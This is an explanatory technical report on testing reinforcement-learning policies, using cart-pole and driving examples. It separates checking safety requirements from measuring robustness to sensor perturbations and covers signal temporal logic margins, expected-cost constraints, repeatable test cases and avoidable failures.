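# Testing a policy against safety requirements and measuring its robustness to perturbations

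## Two different questions about a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent tries actions in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network with thousands to millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone how the agent will behave. Developers therefore have to run the policy and observe the agent's behavior before they let it steer a car or land a drone.

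Such runs can answer two questions. The first is whether the policy meets its stated safety requirements. The second is how much disturbance, such as sensor noise or a change in the physics, the policy can take before its behaviour changes or gets worse. The answers are easy to confuse because both questions concern safety and both kinds of test can end with a crash in a simulator.

### The cart-pole task

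A small benchmark called cart-pole illustrates the difference. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state at each moment consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is still up. In this version, the run ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, or when 200 steps have passed.

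One complete run is called an episode. Episodes are modeled with a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′, a, s) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing earlier than s affects this probability. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A policy π is a function from S to A. An episode is a list (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ) that runs from a starting state to an end state, with each action aᵢ equal to π(sᵢ).

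Strictly speaking, an agent acts on an observation, not on the state itself. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for testing policies, adds to the model a function that maps each state to the agent's observation, which may omit part of the state. The distinction matters for testing because a tester can falsify the observation without changing the cart's actual position.

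A requirement is a condition on behaviour that an episode satisfies or violates, whatever reward it earned. Zolfagharian and colleagues set one for cart-pole: the cart must never go more than 2.4 units from the centre. A falling pole does not count against the agent. They treat it as a normal way for an episode to end, whereas running off the track can cause damage. An agent that drops the pole at once in the middle of the track therefore meets the requirement and earns next to nothing. One that balances for 150 steps and then rolls off the end breaks it with a respectable score. (Hence their separation of functional faults, which are violated requirements, from reward faults, which are low totals.)

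Their trained agent averaged a reward of 124 out of a possible 200. That average doesn't show that the agent ran off the track in about a third of its episodes when started from random states, even without any attack.

### What perturbation tests leave out

For cart-pole, the question about requirements has a yes-or-no answer in each episode. The episode passes if |xₜ| ≤ 2.4 at every step t, where xₜ is the cart's position relative to the centre of the track. Compliance means satisfying the requirement under the operating conditions it was written for. In the simplest case, these are nominal conditions, meaning the environment and sensor behaviour that the developers expect the agent to encounter, with no added disturbance.

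The question about disturbance needs more apparatus. The tester chooses a perturbation, which is a change to the agent's observations, its actions or the environment's dynamics. The tester also sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the test allows, and picks a quantity Q to watch, for instance the total reward. The result is a loss:

loss(ε) = Q without perturbation − the lowest Q under any perturbation of size at most ε

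A policy is robust if its loss is small. The formula compares the policy only with its own undisturbed performance, not with any requirement.

Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguished testing a learned policy against its safety requirements from measuring its robustness. They wrote that most existing work on testing such agents relied on adversarial attacks, in which a tester alters states or actions to mislead the agent. They objected that these attacks often produce states that could not occur in reality, and that the attacks are meant to measure robustness, which leaves open whether the policy meets its requirements.

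The point about realism is the weaker of the two, because an attack can stay within the errors that a real sensor makes. The method that Zolfagharian and colleagues propose also shifts the cart's position or the pole's angle slightly in the middle of some episodes, which they defend as typical of imprecise sensors. Their method differs from an attack in how it defines failure. They count an episode as a failure only if the cart leaves the track, whereas an attacker can claim success as soon as the agent pushes left where it would have pushed right, even if it recovers two steps later and the cart stays on the track. Conversely, a policy may run the cart off the track without any disturbance, and measuring how far its reward falls under attack will not show this failure.

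Gross and colleagues describe both tests on a simulated spacecraft that has learned to land. In the first, a search tries different starting altitudes and fuel levels until it finds some that lead the craft to crash or run out of fuel. The instruments read correctly, so the fault lies in how the policy flies from that start. In the second, the tester gives the agent an altitude reading that is too high, so it fires its thrusters late and crashes. Here the policy may have flown well for the altitude it was given, and a better altimeter might be the cheaper repair. Someone reading a log that recorded only "crashed" could not distinguish the two failures.

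The vocabulary has largely settled on this distinction. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for example, associates safety with preventing actions that have undesirable or catastrophic outcomes, and robustness with performing reliably under model uncertainty or adversarial perturbation.

### The older division in software engineering

Software engineers have long used a similar pair of tests. Conformance testing checks a product against a specification, such as whether a compiler accepts every program that the language standard allows. IEEE has defined robustness since 1990 as the degree to which a system functions correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful conditions. VALU3S's *Model-based robustness testing*, a method description from a European research project, explains the difference in terms of a contract under which the system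 must operate as specified if the preconditions hold. Functional tests check that it does, while robustness tests break the preconditions and observe how close to specification the system stays.

The word "correctly" in the IEEE definition seems to call for a specification of correct behaviour under abuse, but testers have often worked without one. In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) used a tool called Ballista to test 233 operating-system functions. For each type of parameter they kept a pool of ordinary and awkward values, such as zero, the largest possible integer or a pointer to nothing, and they called every function with combinations drawn from the pools. Their specification was that the function "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". Across ten operating systems, between 42% and 63% of the functions crashed or hung on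 some input. A function that returned a wrong answer could still pass, and Kropp and colleagues acknowledge that a response they class as robust may be incorrect.

Perturbation testing doesn't require anyone to define the right behaviour, because testers can compare the disturbed model with the undisturbed one. This helps explain why it came first for learned models as well. In a doctoral thesis on testing such models, Enişer (2025) observes that researchers have addressed robustness, while specifying and checking general functional correctness remains difficult.

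Aviation practice separates the two kinds of testing less sharply than Zolfagharian and colleagues do, because it treats robustness testing as part of requirements-based testing. DO-178C, the guidance that makers of airborne software have followed since 2011, distinguishes normal-range test cases from robustness test cases but places both under requirements-based test selection. The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), which the US aviation regulator, the FAA, wrote for its reviewing engineers, reproduces a note added in the new edition: "Robustness test cases are requirements-based." According to the note, the criteria for robustness testing cannot be fully met unless the requirements specify the correct response to abnormal inputs. If a test exposes a gap in the requirements, the developer should amend them. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes,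 the note was added because some developers had mistaken robustness tests for an extra on top of the requirements-based ones. *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the standard's users' group, also says that test cases should come from requirements at every level of rigour from A to D.

A tester chooses the conditions under which to run the system and, separately, the standard by which to judge it. An avionics engineer varies the conditions but keeps the requirement as the standard, whereas the attacks that Zolfagharian and colleagues criticised vary the conditions and also drop the requirement. The avionics practice is hard to apply to a learned policy. An engineer can write a rule for what a flight computer should do when an altitude reading is out of range, but nobody can write one for every slightly wrong reading of a pole's angle. About all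 one can demand in that case is that the cart still be on the track at the end.

### Four cart-pole policies

The two questions use different standards, so how well a policy does on one doesn't determine how well it does on the other. The table shows this with four invented policies. The requirement is the 2.4-unit limit, and the perturbation is an error of up to 0.3 units in the reading of the cart's position. The measured quantity is the total reward, which equals the number of steps because none of the four policies ever drops the pole.

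| Policy | Nominal conditions | Worst case with the reading wrong by up to 0.3 | Meets the requirement under nominal conditions | Loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | Stays within 0.5 units for 200 steps | Stays within 0.8 units for 200 steps | Yes | 0 |
| Overcorrecting | Stays within 0.5 units for 200 steps | Leaves the track at step 90 | Yes | 110 |
| Erratic | Leaves the track at step 150 | Leaves the track at step 60 | No | 90 |
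| Drifting | Leaves the track at step 150 | Leaves the track at step 150 | No | 0 |

The centred policy is desirable, and the erratic one would fail any sensible test. The other two policies are the reason to treat meeting safety requirements and being robust to perturbations as separate questions.

Without sensor error, the overcorrecting policy behaves exactly like the centred one. But it reacts so sharply to the position reading that a small error causes widening swings until the cart leaves the track. Testing compliance under nominal conditions cannot reveal this weakness, no matter how many episodes are run. Kropp and colleagues mention a failure of the same type, in which navigation software from the Ariane 4 rocket was reused in Ariane 5, encountered flight conditions it had not been built for, and was a root cause of the loss of flight 501.

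*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) argues that a policy vulnerable to attack "cannot be regarded as truly safe in the physical world". Whether to call the overcorrecting policy safe depends largely on where the sensor error comes from. If the real cart's sensor is routinely off by 0.3 units, that error is part of the operating conditions, and the policy fails the requirement. If only an intruder with access to the wiring could produce the error, the policy meets the requirement, and its owner has a separate security problem to consider.

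Suppose the drifting policy balances the pole using only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The pole stays up, but the cart rolls slowly to the right and leaves the track at step 150. Because the policy ignores the position reading, an error in that reading doesn't change its decisions. The policy is therefore perfectly robust on this test, even though it violates its requirement every time. Its reward of 150 is also higher than the 124 that the real agent of Zolfagharian and colleagues averaged.

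The result of a robustness test on the drifting policy depends on what the test guarantees. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) describes two earlier ways of adapting robustness certificates from systems such as image classifiers to agents. One certifies that no perturbation within the budget changes the policy's action, and the other certifies a minimum total reward. The drifting policy would qualify for the first certificate for a position error of any size, and for the second with a reward of 150. The paper's own method certifies safety instead, and it defines the certified budget as zero for any policy that is unsafe when unperturbed. The drifting policy therefore has a certified budget of zero. This is the right result, but the method produces it only because the definition includes the safety requirement.

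### Three meanings of "robustness"

Papers on testing policies use "robustness" for at least three different things. This report has so far used it to mean resistance to perturbation. A second meaning comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements that unfold over time. An STL formula gives each episode a number, called the "robustness value", that measures how far the episode is from violating the requirement. For the 2.4-unit limit, this value is 2.4 minus the cart's greatest distance from the centre, so the centred policy scores 1.9 under nominal conditions. The overcorrecting policy also scores 1.9 because its undisturbed episode is the same, even though a small sensor error ruins its performance.

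The remaining use is the loosest and means only that an agent seldom fails. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) wanted "robust" agents on which to compare search methods. They ran each candidate from 1,000 random configurations and selected agents with low failure rates: 1.1% for a hill-climbing car, 1.6% for a two-legged walking robot and 7.2% for a car in simulated city traffic. They varied the starting situations but did not alter the agents' sensor readings or actions. The failures also include not achieving the goal, such as not reaching the top of the hill within 200 steps. These percentages are closer to a measure of compliance, with reaching the goal as part of the requirement, and are not evidence about how the agents handle sensor noise.

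From here on, "robustness" means how little a chosen quantity (action, reward or safety cost) worsens under perturbation. Safety cost is a penalty for unsafe steps, kept separate from the reward. "STL margin" means the number from temporal logic, and "failure rate" means the share of failed episodes. A policy's tolerance, which is what the avionics engineers test for, is the set of perturbations under which the policy still satisfies a given requirement. The centred policy's tolerance contains every position error up to 0.3 units. The overcorrecting policy's tolerance contains the case of no error but not every error up to 0.3, and the drifting policy's tolerance is empty.

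## Writing a requirement that an episode can pass or fail

People state safety requirements in sentences, such as "the car must not hit anything" or "the cart must stay on the track". To test a policy against one, a tester has to turn it into a condition that a computer can check on a recorded episode. If the condition loses part of the sentence's meaning, the policy may pass a test of something slightly different from what its developers wanted.

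### Faulty states

The simplest requirement is that certain states must never occur. Zolfagharian and colleagues call such states faulty. In cart-pole, a state is faulty if the cart's true position is beyond the 2.4-unit limit. An episode has a functional fault if it contains at least one faulty state, and a reward fault if its total reward falls below a threshold that the tester sets.

One example is a self-driving car on a highway. The agent gains a point for each time step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below, and the episode ends after ten seconds or at a collision. A collision is a functional fault. Driving at 25 miles per hour without a collision is a reward fault, because the agent's total reward is low.

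The safety requirement should be separate from the reward because unsafe behaviour often increases the reward. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that a car ignoring stop signs arrives sooner, so it scores higher if the reward depends on arrival time. They add that an unsafe episode's total reward can remain acceptable even when it includes a penalty for unsafe actions.

Suppose a trip earns 100 points minus one per second. It takes 60 seconds without stopping, and stopping at each of its four stop signs adds five seconds. A car that stops at every sign earns 20 points, and a car that ignores them all earns 40. With a penalty of 3 points per ignored sign, the second car still scores higher, with 28. A penalty of 10 points reverses the order, because the second car then earns zero. But a car that stops at every sign and loses another 20 seconds in traffic also earns zero, so a tester who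 sees only the total cannot tell which car ignored the signs. A larger penalty may help to train a better policy, but the tester still needs a separate check for ignored signs.

### Conditions that unfold over time

Many requirements concern the order or timing of events, and a set of faulty states defined by the car's position and speed cannot express them. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example "the vehicle must come to a stop in the next 3 seconds". A moving car violates this requirement only if three seconds have passed since the order to stop. Zhang and colleagues also say that developers cannot encode this requirement directly as a reward, which in their model depends only on the current state.

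One remedy is to include the recent past in the state. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) does this by making each state of the model a list of the last several regions a robot visited. The model grows quickly as the list gets longer. For testing, it is usually easier to leave the model unchanged and write the requirement as a formula about the whole episode.

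Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, is a language for such formulas. Its basic unit is a predicate of the form f(s) > 0, where s is the recorded signal, such as the cart's position over time. "The cart is on the track" becomes 2.4 − |x| > 0. Larger formulas grow out of smaller ones by the following grammar:

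φ ::= f(s) > 0 | not φ | φ and ψ | φ until[a,b] ψ

The vertical bars separate the permitted forms. "φ until[a,b] ψ" holds at step t if ψ is true at some step between t + a and t + b, and φ holds up to that point. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually[a,b] φ" means that φ is true at least once between t + a and t + b, and "always[a,b] φ" means that φ is true throughout that interval.

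The STL margin of an episode is positive if the episode satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the rules for computing it. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the margin of φ at step t, the rules for an episode recorded step by step are:

| Formula | Margin at step t |
|---|---|
| f(s) > 0 | f(sₜ) |
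| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for each t′ from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest margin of φ between t and t′; the result is the largest of these |

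For "always |x| < 2.4", the rules pick out the smallest value of 2.4 − |x| in the episode. An episode whose largest displacement is 2.1 units therefore has a margin of 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. One that reaches 2.6 units has a margin of −0.2. (In the benchmark the run stops as soon as the cart passes 2.4, so the simulator would have to let the cart roll on to produce this second value.)

Deshmukh and colleagues count a requirement as satisfied when the margin is exactly zero, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) do not in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*. The cart-pole requirement allows the cart to be exactly 2.4 units out, so zero should count as a pass here.

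The size of the margin also depends on how the tester writes the predicate. Dividing 2.4 − |x| by 2.4 doesn't change any verdict, but it shrinks the margin of 0.3 to 0.125. This matters when a formula combines different quantities. Zhang and colleagues test a simulated car that must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, so the margin of each episode is the smaller of a distance and a speed. Measuring the distance in feet instead of metres may change which one is smaller.

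### A rule inside a rule

STL becomes more useful when one timed condition contains another. Suppose the developers also want the cart to recover after a wide excursion: whenever it passes 2.0 units, it must return to within 0.5 units of the centre in 50 steps. As a formula, this is

always[0,150] ( if |x| > 2.0, then eventually[0,50] |x| < 0.5 )

"If A, then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B", so by the table the margin of the inner part at step t is the larger of two numbers:

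- 2.0 − |xₜ|
- 0.5 − (the smallest |x| between steps t and t + 50)

The margin of the episode is the lowest value this gives at any step from 0 to 150. For example, the cart might swing out to 2.1 units at step 80, return to 0.3 units by step 120 and stay there. At step 80 the two numbers are −0.1 and 0.2, and the larger is 0.2. If no other step gives a lower value, the episode satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.2.

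Now suppose the cart gets no closer than 0.9 units in the 50 steps after its peak. The numbers at step 80 are −0.1 and −0.4, so the episode violates the rule with a margin of −0.1. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes the size of the margin as the strength of satisfaction or violation, but here it differs from the distance by which the cart missed its target, which was 0.4 units. The margin is only −0.1 because the episode would also have satisfied the rule if the cart had turned back 0.1 units earlier and never triggered it.

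The outer interval stops at step 150 because an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and a cart that passes 2.0 at step 180 would not have 50 steps left to return. Jones and colleagues use the term "horizon length" for the number of samples needed to evaluate a formula. The nested intervals add up, so the horizon here is 150 + 50 = 200 steps.

An episode can still end too early to give a verdict. Suppose the cart peaks at 2.1 units at step 80 and the pole falls at step 100, with the cart 1.2 units from the centre and on its way back. Only 20 of the 50 steps allowed for its return have passed, so the cart could still have returned in time. Deshmukh and colleagues handle unfinished episodes by computing an interval that contains the margin of every possible continuation. For the inner part of the rule at step 80, the margin could be anywhere from −0.1, if the cart stayed away from the centre, to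 0.5, if it reached the exact centre. If the interval is wholly above zero, the episode satisfies the formula whatever happens next, and if it is wholly below zero, the episode violates it. Here the interval contains zero, so the verdict is what *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls "unknown".

These intervals are useful while a simulation is still running. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped each run as soon as its verdict was certain, which saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses them during training, when the agent needs feedback before the episode ends.

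Once the pole has fallen, though, waiting longer cannot determine whether the episode passes. The tester could count an undecided episode as a pass if some continuation would have satisfied the rule, but a policy could then pass by dropping the pole every time the cart strays past 2.0 units. Counting the episode as a failure if some continuation would have violated the rule prevents this, but it also fails a cart that was heading safely back. The developers' original sentence doesn't specify which treatment is right, so they have to decide which one they intended.

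### The margin and disturbances

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved, for a closely related logic, that if a recorded signal satisfies a formula with margin ε, every signal within distance ε of it also satisfies the formula. This result covers only signals close to the recorded one, so a large margin is not evidence that the policy can withstand disturbance. Fainekos and Pappas plot two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One barely meets it, and adding a little random noise to the plotted curve is enough to break the requirement.

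For a cart whose largest displacement is 2.1 units, the result means that any path less than 0.3 units away from the recorded one at every step also stays on the track. It doesn't rule out that a position sensor error of 0.01 units could send the cart down a completely different path. To draw a conclusion about disturbances, Fainekos and Pappas must also assume that disturbances of a given size move the system's path by at most δ, with δ smaller than ε.

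The guarantee does not apply to the overcorrecting policy described earlier, because a small sensor error moves the cart's path by more than its margin of 1.9. Establishing δ is the hard part for a neural-network policy, and a tester cannot determine it from the undisturbed episode. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the margin as the "signed distance from violation", which here means the distance of one signal.

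Even when the margin is a distance, it can be too low. Fainekos and Pappas show that the recursive rules give a cautious estimate of how far a signal is from violating the formula. For example, the condition "x < 1 or x > −1" holds for every possible position, so no change to the path could violate it, but the rules give it a margin of only 1 when the cart is at the centre.

The margin also doesn't measure lateness. A cart that gets back to 0.3 units after 10 steps can have the same margin as one that needs all 50, although a one-step delay would make the second cart break the rule. Wang and colleagues therefore separately measure how many steps the signal could shift in time before the verdict changed.

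### From one episode to a policy

A formula applies to one episode, but developers want to evaluate the policy, which can produce a different episode each time because starting states vary and the environment may be random. There are three common ways to extend a formula from one episode to the whole policy.

Zhang and colleagues use what they call strict satisfaction: no episode that the policy could possibly produce has a negative margin, however unlikely it is. A weaker condition limits the probability of a violation:

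P(the episode violates the requirement) ≤ δ

The remaining approach replaces the verdict with a safety cost. It uses a constrained Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added cost function c and a limit ξ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe its constraint as one of the most popular in the field:

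E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ ξ

E is the average over all episodes the policy can produce, weighted by their probability, and γ discounts later costs as it discounts later rewards.

A policy can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose the cart must stay within 2.0 units of the centre, and each step beyond this limit adds an undiscounted cost of 1. The episode continues after the cart crosses the limit, so it can include many unsafe steps. The table compares three invented policies.

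| Policy | Unsafe episodes | Mean cost | No unsafe episode possible | At most 2% of episodes unsafe | Mean cost at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 100 has 50 unsafe steps | 1% | 0.5 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Every episode has 1 unsafe step | 100% | 1 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 1 episode in 100 has 150 unsafe steps | 1% | 1.5 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The policy in the top row has a mean cost of 50 / 100 = 0.5, which is below the limit of 1, although one episode in a hundred is unsafe. If an unsafe step meant a collision with a person, few people would accept that policy, but the mean cost would not show the problem. The policy in the middle row is unsafe in every episode and still meets the cost limit.

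An average cost is the right measure when harm adds up, as with wear on a motor or exposure to a chemical, but it suits collisions poorly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* about robots, for which a natural requirement is that the probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode stays below a threshold. They express this requirement using the average of a function of the whole episode, which is 1 if the robot was safe throughout and 0 otherwise. In general, a sum of per-step costs cannot reproduce that function, because a second unsafe step adds to the sum but leaves the function at 0.

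The two measures are still related. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

which holds because every unsafe episode contributes at least 1 to the count. A developer who wants at most 1% of episodes to be unsafe can therefore require an average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps. This is sufficient but may be far too strict: the policy in the top row has exactly 1% unsafe episodes, and its average is 50 times that limit. A limit of 1 gives no protection at all, since every probability is at most 1. The two sides are equal only if no episode can have more than one unsafe step. That is the case for the original cart-pole requirement, where the run ends the moment the cart passes 2.4 units.

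Discounting widens the gap by giving later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at step 200 adds only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 to the total. A crash at that step therefore counts about an eighth as much in the constraint as an immediate one, even though it could hurt someone in front of the cart just as badly.

Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of expected cost largely to its convenience in training. The cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into a weighted sum and use standard methods. Limits on the probability of violation are much harder to optimise directly, and most of the surveyed work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. These are good reasons to use expected cost in training but not in testing, because a tester can count the unsafe episodes in the recordings whichever constraint the developers used in training.

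*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* gives another reason to count them. It examines problems in which some policies would earn more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit. The paper calls these policies "tempting" and proves that they all break the limit. The car that ignores stop signs is an example if its penalty is small and the limit on ignored signs is tight. The paper also proves that, in a slightly broader class of policies, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. An agent that has learned its task perfectly will therefore use up its whole allowance on average, and individual episodes can go well over the limit.

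Averaging the STL margin raises a similar problem. If 99 episodes have a margin of 1.9 and one has a margin of −0.2, the mean is still a high 1.879, even though the cart ran off the track in one episode. Jones and colleagues nevertheless found the mean margin useful as a training target. In their simulated robot-navigation tasks, policies trained to maximise it did better than policies trained to maximise the probability of satisfaction, and in some cases they also satisfied the formula more often when training episodes were few. The margin gives a learning agent more information than a pass-or-fail result because it measures how close a failed episode came to passing.

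For a final verdict on safety, "never" is most naturally read as strict satisfaction, but no finite number of test runs can establish that for a policy in a random environment. Testing enough episodes can usually support, at most, a limit on the probability of violation. That limit is incomplete unless the tester also states how the starting states are drawn, because a policy that fails only when the cart starts near the edge will have a low violation rate if few episodes start there.

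### Requirements that are incomplete or wrong

A policy can satisfy every stated requirement and still be dangerous. Suppose the cart is 2.39 units from the centre and moving outwards at full speed when time runs out at step 200. The episode passes with a margin of 0.01 because the cart never passed 2.4 units, although it would have left the track a moment later. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car on a highway collects a point at every step for exceeding 60 miles per hour and drives so fast that it becomes hard to control. If the car happens not to hit anything within ten seconds, the episode has neither a functional fault nor a low reward.

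Both gaps arise because the requirements cover only the final accident, not the conditions that lead to it. Adding a speed limit helps, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulated car, but someone has to choose the limit. If it is too high for a wet road, cars that cannot stop in time will pass the test.

A formula can also be a poor translation of a sensible sentence. The recovery rule requires the cart to come within 0.5 units of the centre, which a cart can do by racing through the middle and out the other side. The developers presumably wanted it to settle there. In a later article on monitoring signals, Maler and Ničković give an example that avoids this mistake: within 600 time units of a trigger, a signal must drop below 1 and then stay there for at least 300. The cart-pole version would be

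always[0,120] ( if |x| > 2.0, then eventually[0,50] always[0,30] |x| < 0.5 )

With the added condition, the formula needs 80 steps after the start of each excursion, so a 200-step episode can test only excursions that begin by step 120.

An episode also passes a rule of the form "if A, then B" automatically when A never happens. For example, a policy that keeps the cart within 1.5 units passes the recovery rule in every episode with a margin of at least 0.5, but those passes don't show whether it can recover from 2.0. Testers should therefore report how many episodes triggered the rule as well as how many passed it.

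A policy can comply with a safety requirement without doing its job, like the agent that drops the pole at once. Zolfagharian and colleagues also test an agent on a task called mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Their safety requirement is only that the car must not cross the left border, so a car that stays parked at the bottom for all 200 steps complies. Its failure to do the task shows in its reward of −200, compared with an average of −125 for their trained agent. This is a good reason to report reward faults alongside functional ones even when safety is the main concern.

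Running more episodes against the same formula does not fix these mistakes, because the check applies the mistaken condition every time. Someone who knows the task can help by watching some of the episodes that passed, particularly those with small margins or unusually high rewards, and judging whether they look safe.

It is easier to notice when a requirement is too strict. If the developers require the cart to return from 2.0 units in 5 steps and its motor is too weak for that, every policy that lets the cart get that far will fail, and those failures are evidence against the requirement rather than the policy. Jones and colleagues observe that when no policy can satisfy a formula, all policies have a satisfaction probability of zero, so choosing the one with the highest probability is arbitrary.

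## Test cases, verdicts and failures no policy could avoid

Even a sensible requirement can be impossible to meet from some starting states. If a pole starts almost horizontal, it falls however the agent moves the cart, and the recording looks much like one in which a poor policy let the pole drop. A tester therefore has to decide both whether the episode violated the requirement and whether any policy could have prevented the violation. Checking for a violation is nearly mechanical once the requirement is a formula, but deciding whether it was preventable is harder because that depends on policies that nobody may have trained yet.

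### A repeatable test

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as a starting state together with a random key:

x = (s₀, key)

A simulator's random numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same key. Fixing the key therefore fixes every chance event in the simulation, such as the moment another car joins the road. Running a policy π on x produces one episode, written exec(x, π). The oracle, which is the procedure that decides whether the test passed, applies a testing criterion TC to that episode:

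O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

TC returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. For the cart-pole requirement, it returns 1 if the cart is ever more than 2.4 units from the centre. For a requirement about timing, it can return 1 when the STL margin is negative.

With the key fixed, a developer can replay a failure and check a repaired policy under identical conditions. They can also compare two policies without random differences between their tests affecting the result. To make everything repeatable, Betten and colleagues also remove the randomness from the policy by always taking the action that the network rates most likely. This can hide a problem if the agent draws its actions at random in use. If the network gives braking a probability of 60% and accelerating 40%, the agent always brakes in the test, but in use it would accelerate in two out of five such situations on average.

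Testing with a fixed key also misses most of what a random environment can do. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, measured this effect on a simulated two-lane highway that other cars enter and leave at random, a task for which they could compute exact verdicts. With one key per starting state, an average of 79.8 states per run exposed an avoidable failure. The average rose to 588.7 when they judged the states by the probability of a crash instead. Many of the additional states had passed under the single key used in the test.

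The opposite mistake is to blame a policy for a good decision. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry. Braking leads to a crash under 1% of keys, because the car behind fails to stop, and overtaking leads to a crash under 10%. A policy that brakes will fail if the test uses one of the unlucky keys, and a policy that overtakes may pass the same test. The failure was avoidable for that key, but braking was still the right choice. Two definitions separate these cases:

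- For a fixed key, a failure is avoidable if O(x, π) = 1 and O(x, π′) = 0 for some other policy π′.
- Over all keys, the policy is at fault if P(π, s₀) > P\*(s₀), where P(π, s₀) is the probability that π fails from s₀ and P\*(s₀) is the lowest probability that any policy can achieve.

The fixed-key definition is easier for π′ to meet, because π′ has to avoid failure in only one future and may do so by chance. Eniser and colleagues use it as a faster substitute for the definition over all keys, which took them 50 runs per state to estimate a probability. In a simulated moon landing, 98% of the avoidable failures that their fixed-key method reported also met the stricter definition over all keys.

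### Valid starting states

A test is valid if the agent could reach the starting state and could still accomplish the task from there. Many simulators let a tester set each variable separately, which makes it easy to create states that could never occur. Betten and colleagues keep every variable within its permitted range when they alter a state, but a combination of permitted values can still be impossible.

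Eniser and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from an ordinary state, taking a few random actions and using the resulting state. That state is certain to be reachable, but the tested policy might never reach it on its own. This matters little if a human driver sometimes hands over control in awkward situations. If the policy always drives from the start, a failure from such a state is weaker evidence about how it will perform in use.

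Failure can be unavoidable even from a reachable state. Suppose a cart is 2.39 units from the centre and moving outwards at 2 units per second, and the agent acts every 0.02 seconds. One step later the cart is about 2.43 units out, and no ordinary push could have stopped it in time. Such states can make up a large part of a test. Eniser and colleagues looked for ways their moon lander could have avoided its failures and found that at least half were unavoidable. Counting every crash as a defect would therefore have given at least twice the true number of defects.

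Excluding hopeless starts by hand is risky, however, because a rule that excludes too much can remove the situations in which a policy is weak. In mountain car, Kang and colleagues vary only the starting position and keep the velocity fixed, to avoid starts they consider invalid, such as a car at rest at the bottom of the valley. But they describe the task as climbing out of the valley from the bottom. It is better to have evidence that each start is impossible before excluding it.

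### Running another policy from the same start

The most direct evidence that a failure was avoidable is another policy that passes the same test. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if an independently trained reference policy completes the task from the same configuration. On random configurations, their reference policies failed 0% of the time in mountain car and with the walking robot, and 2.5% of the time in city driving, where the tested agent failed 7.2% of the time.

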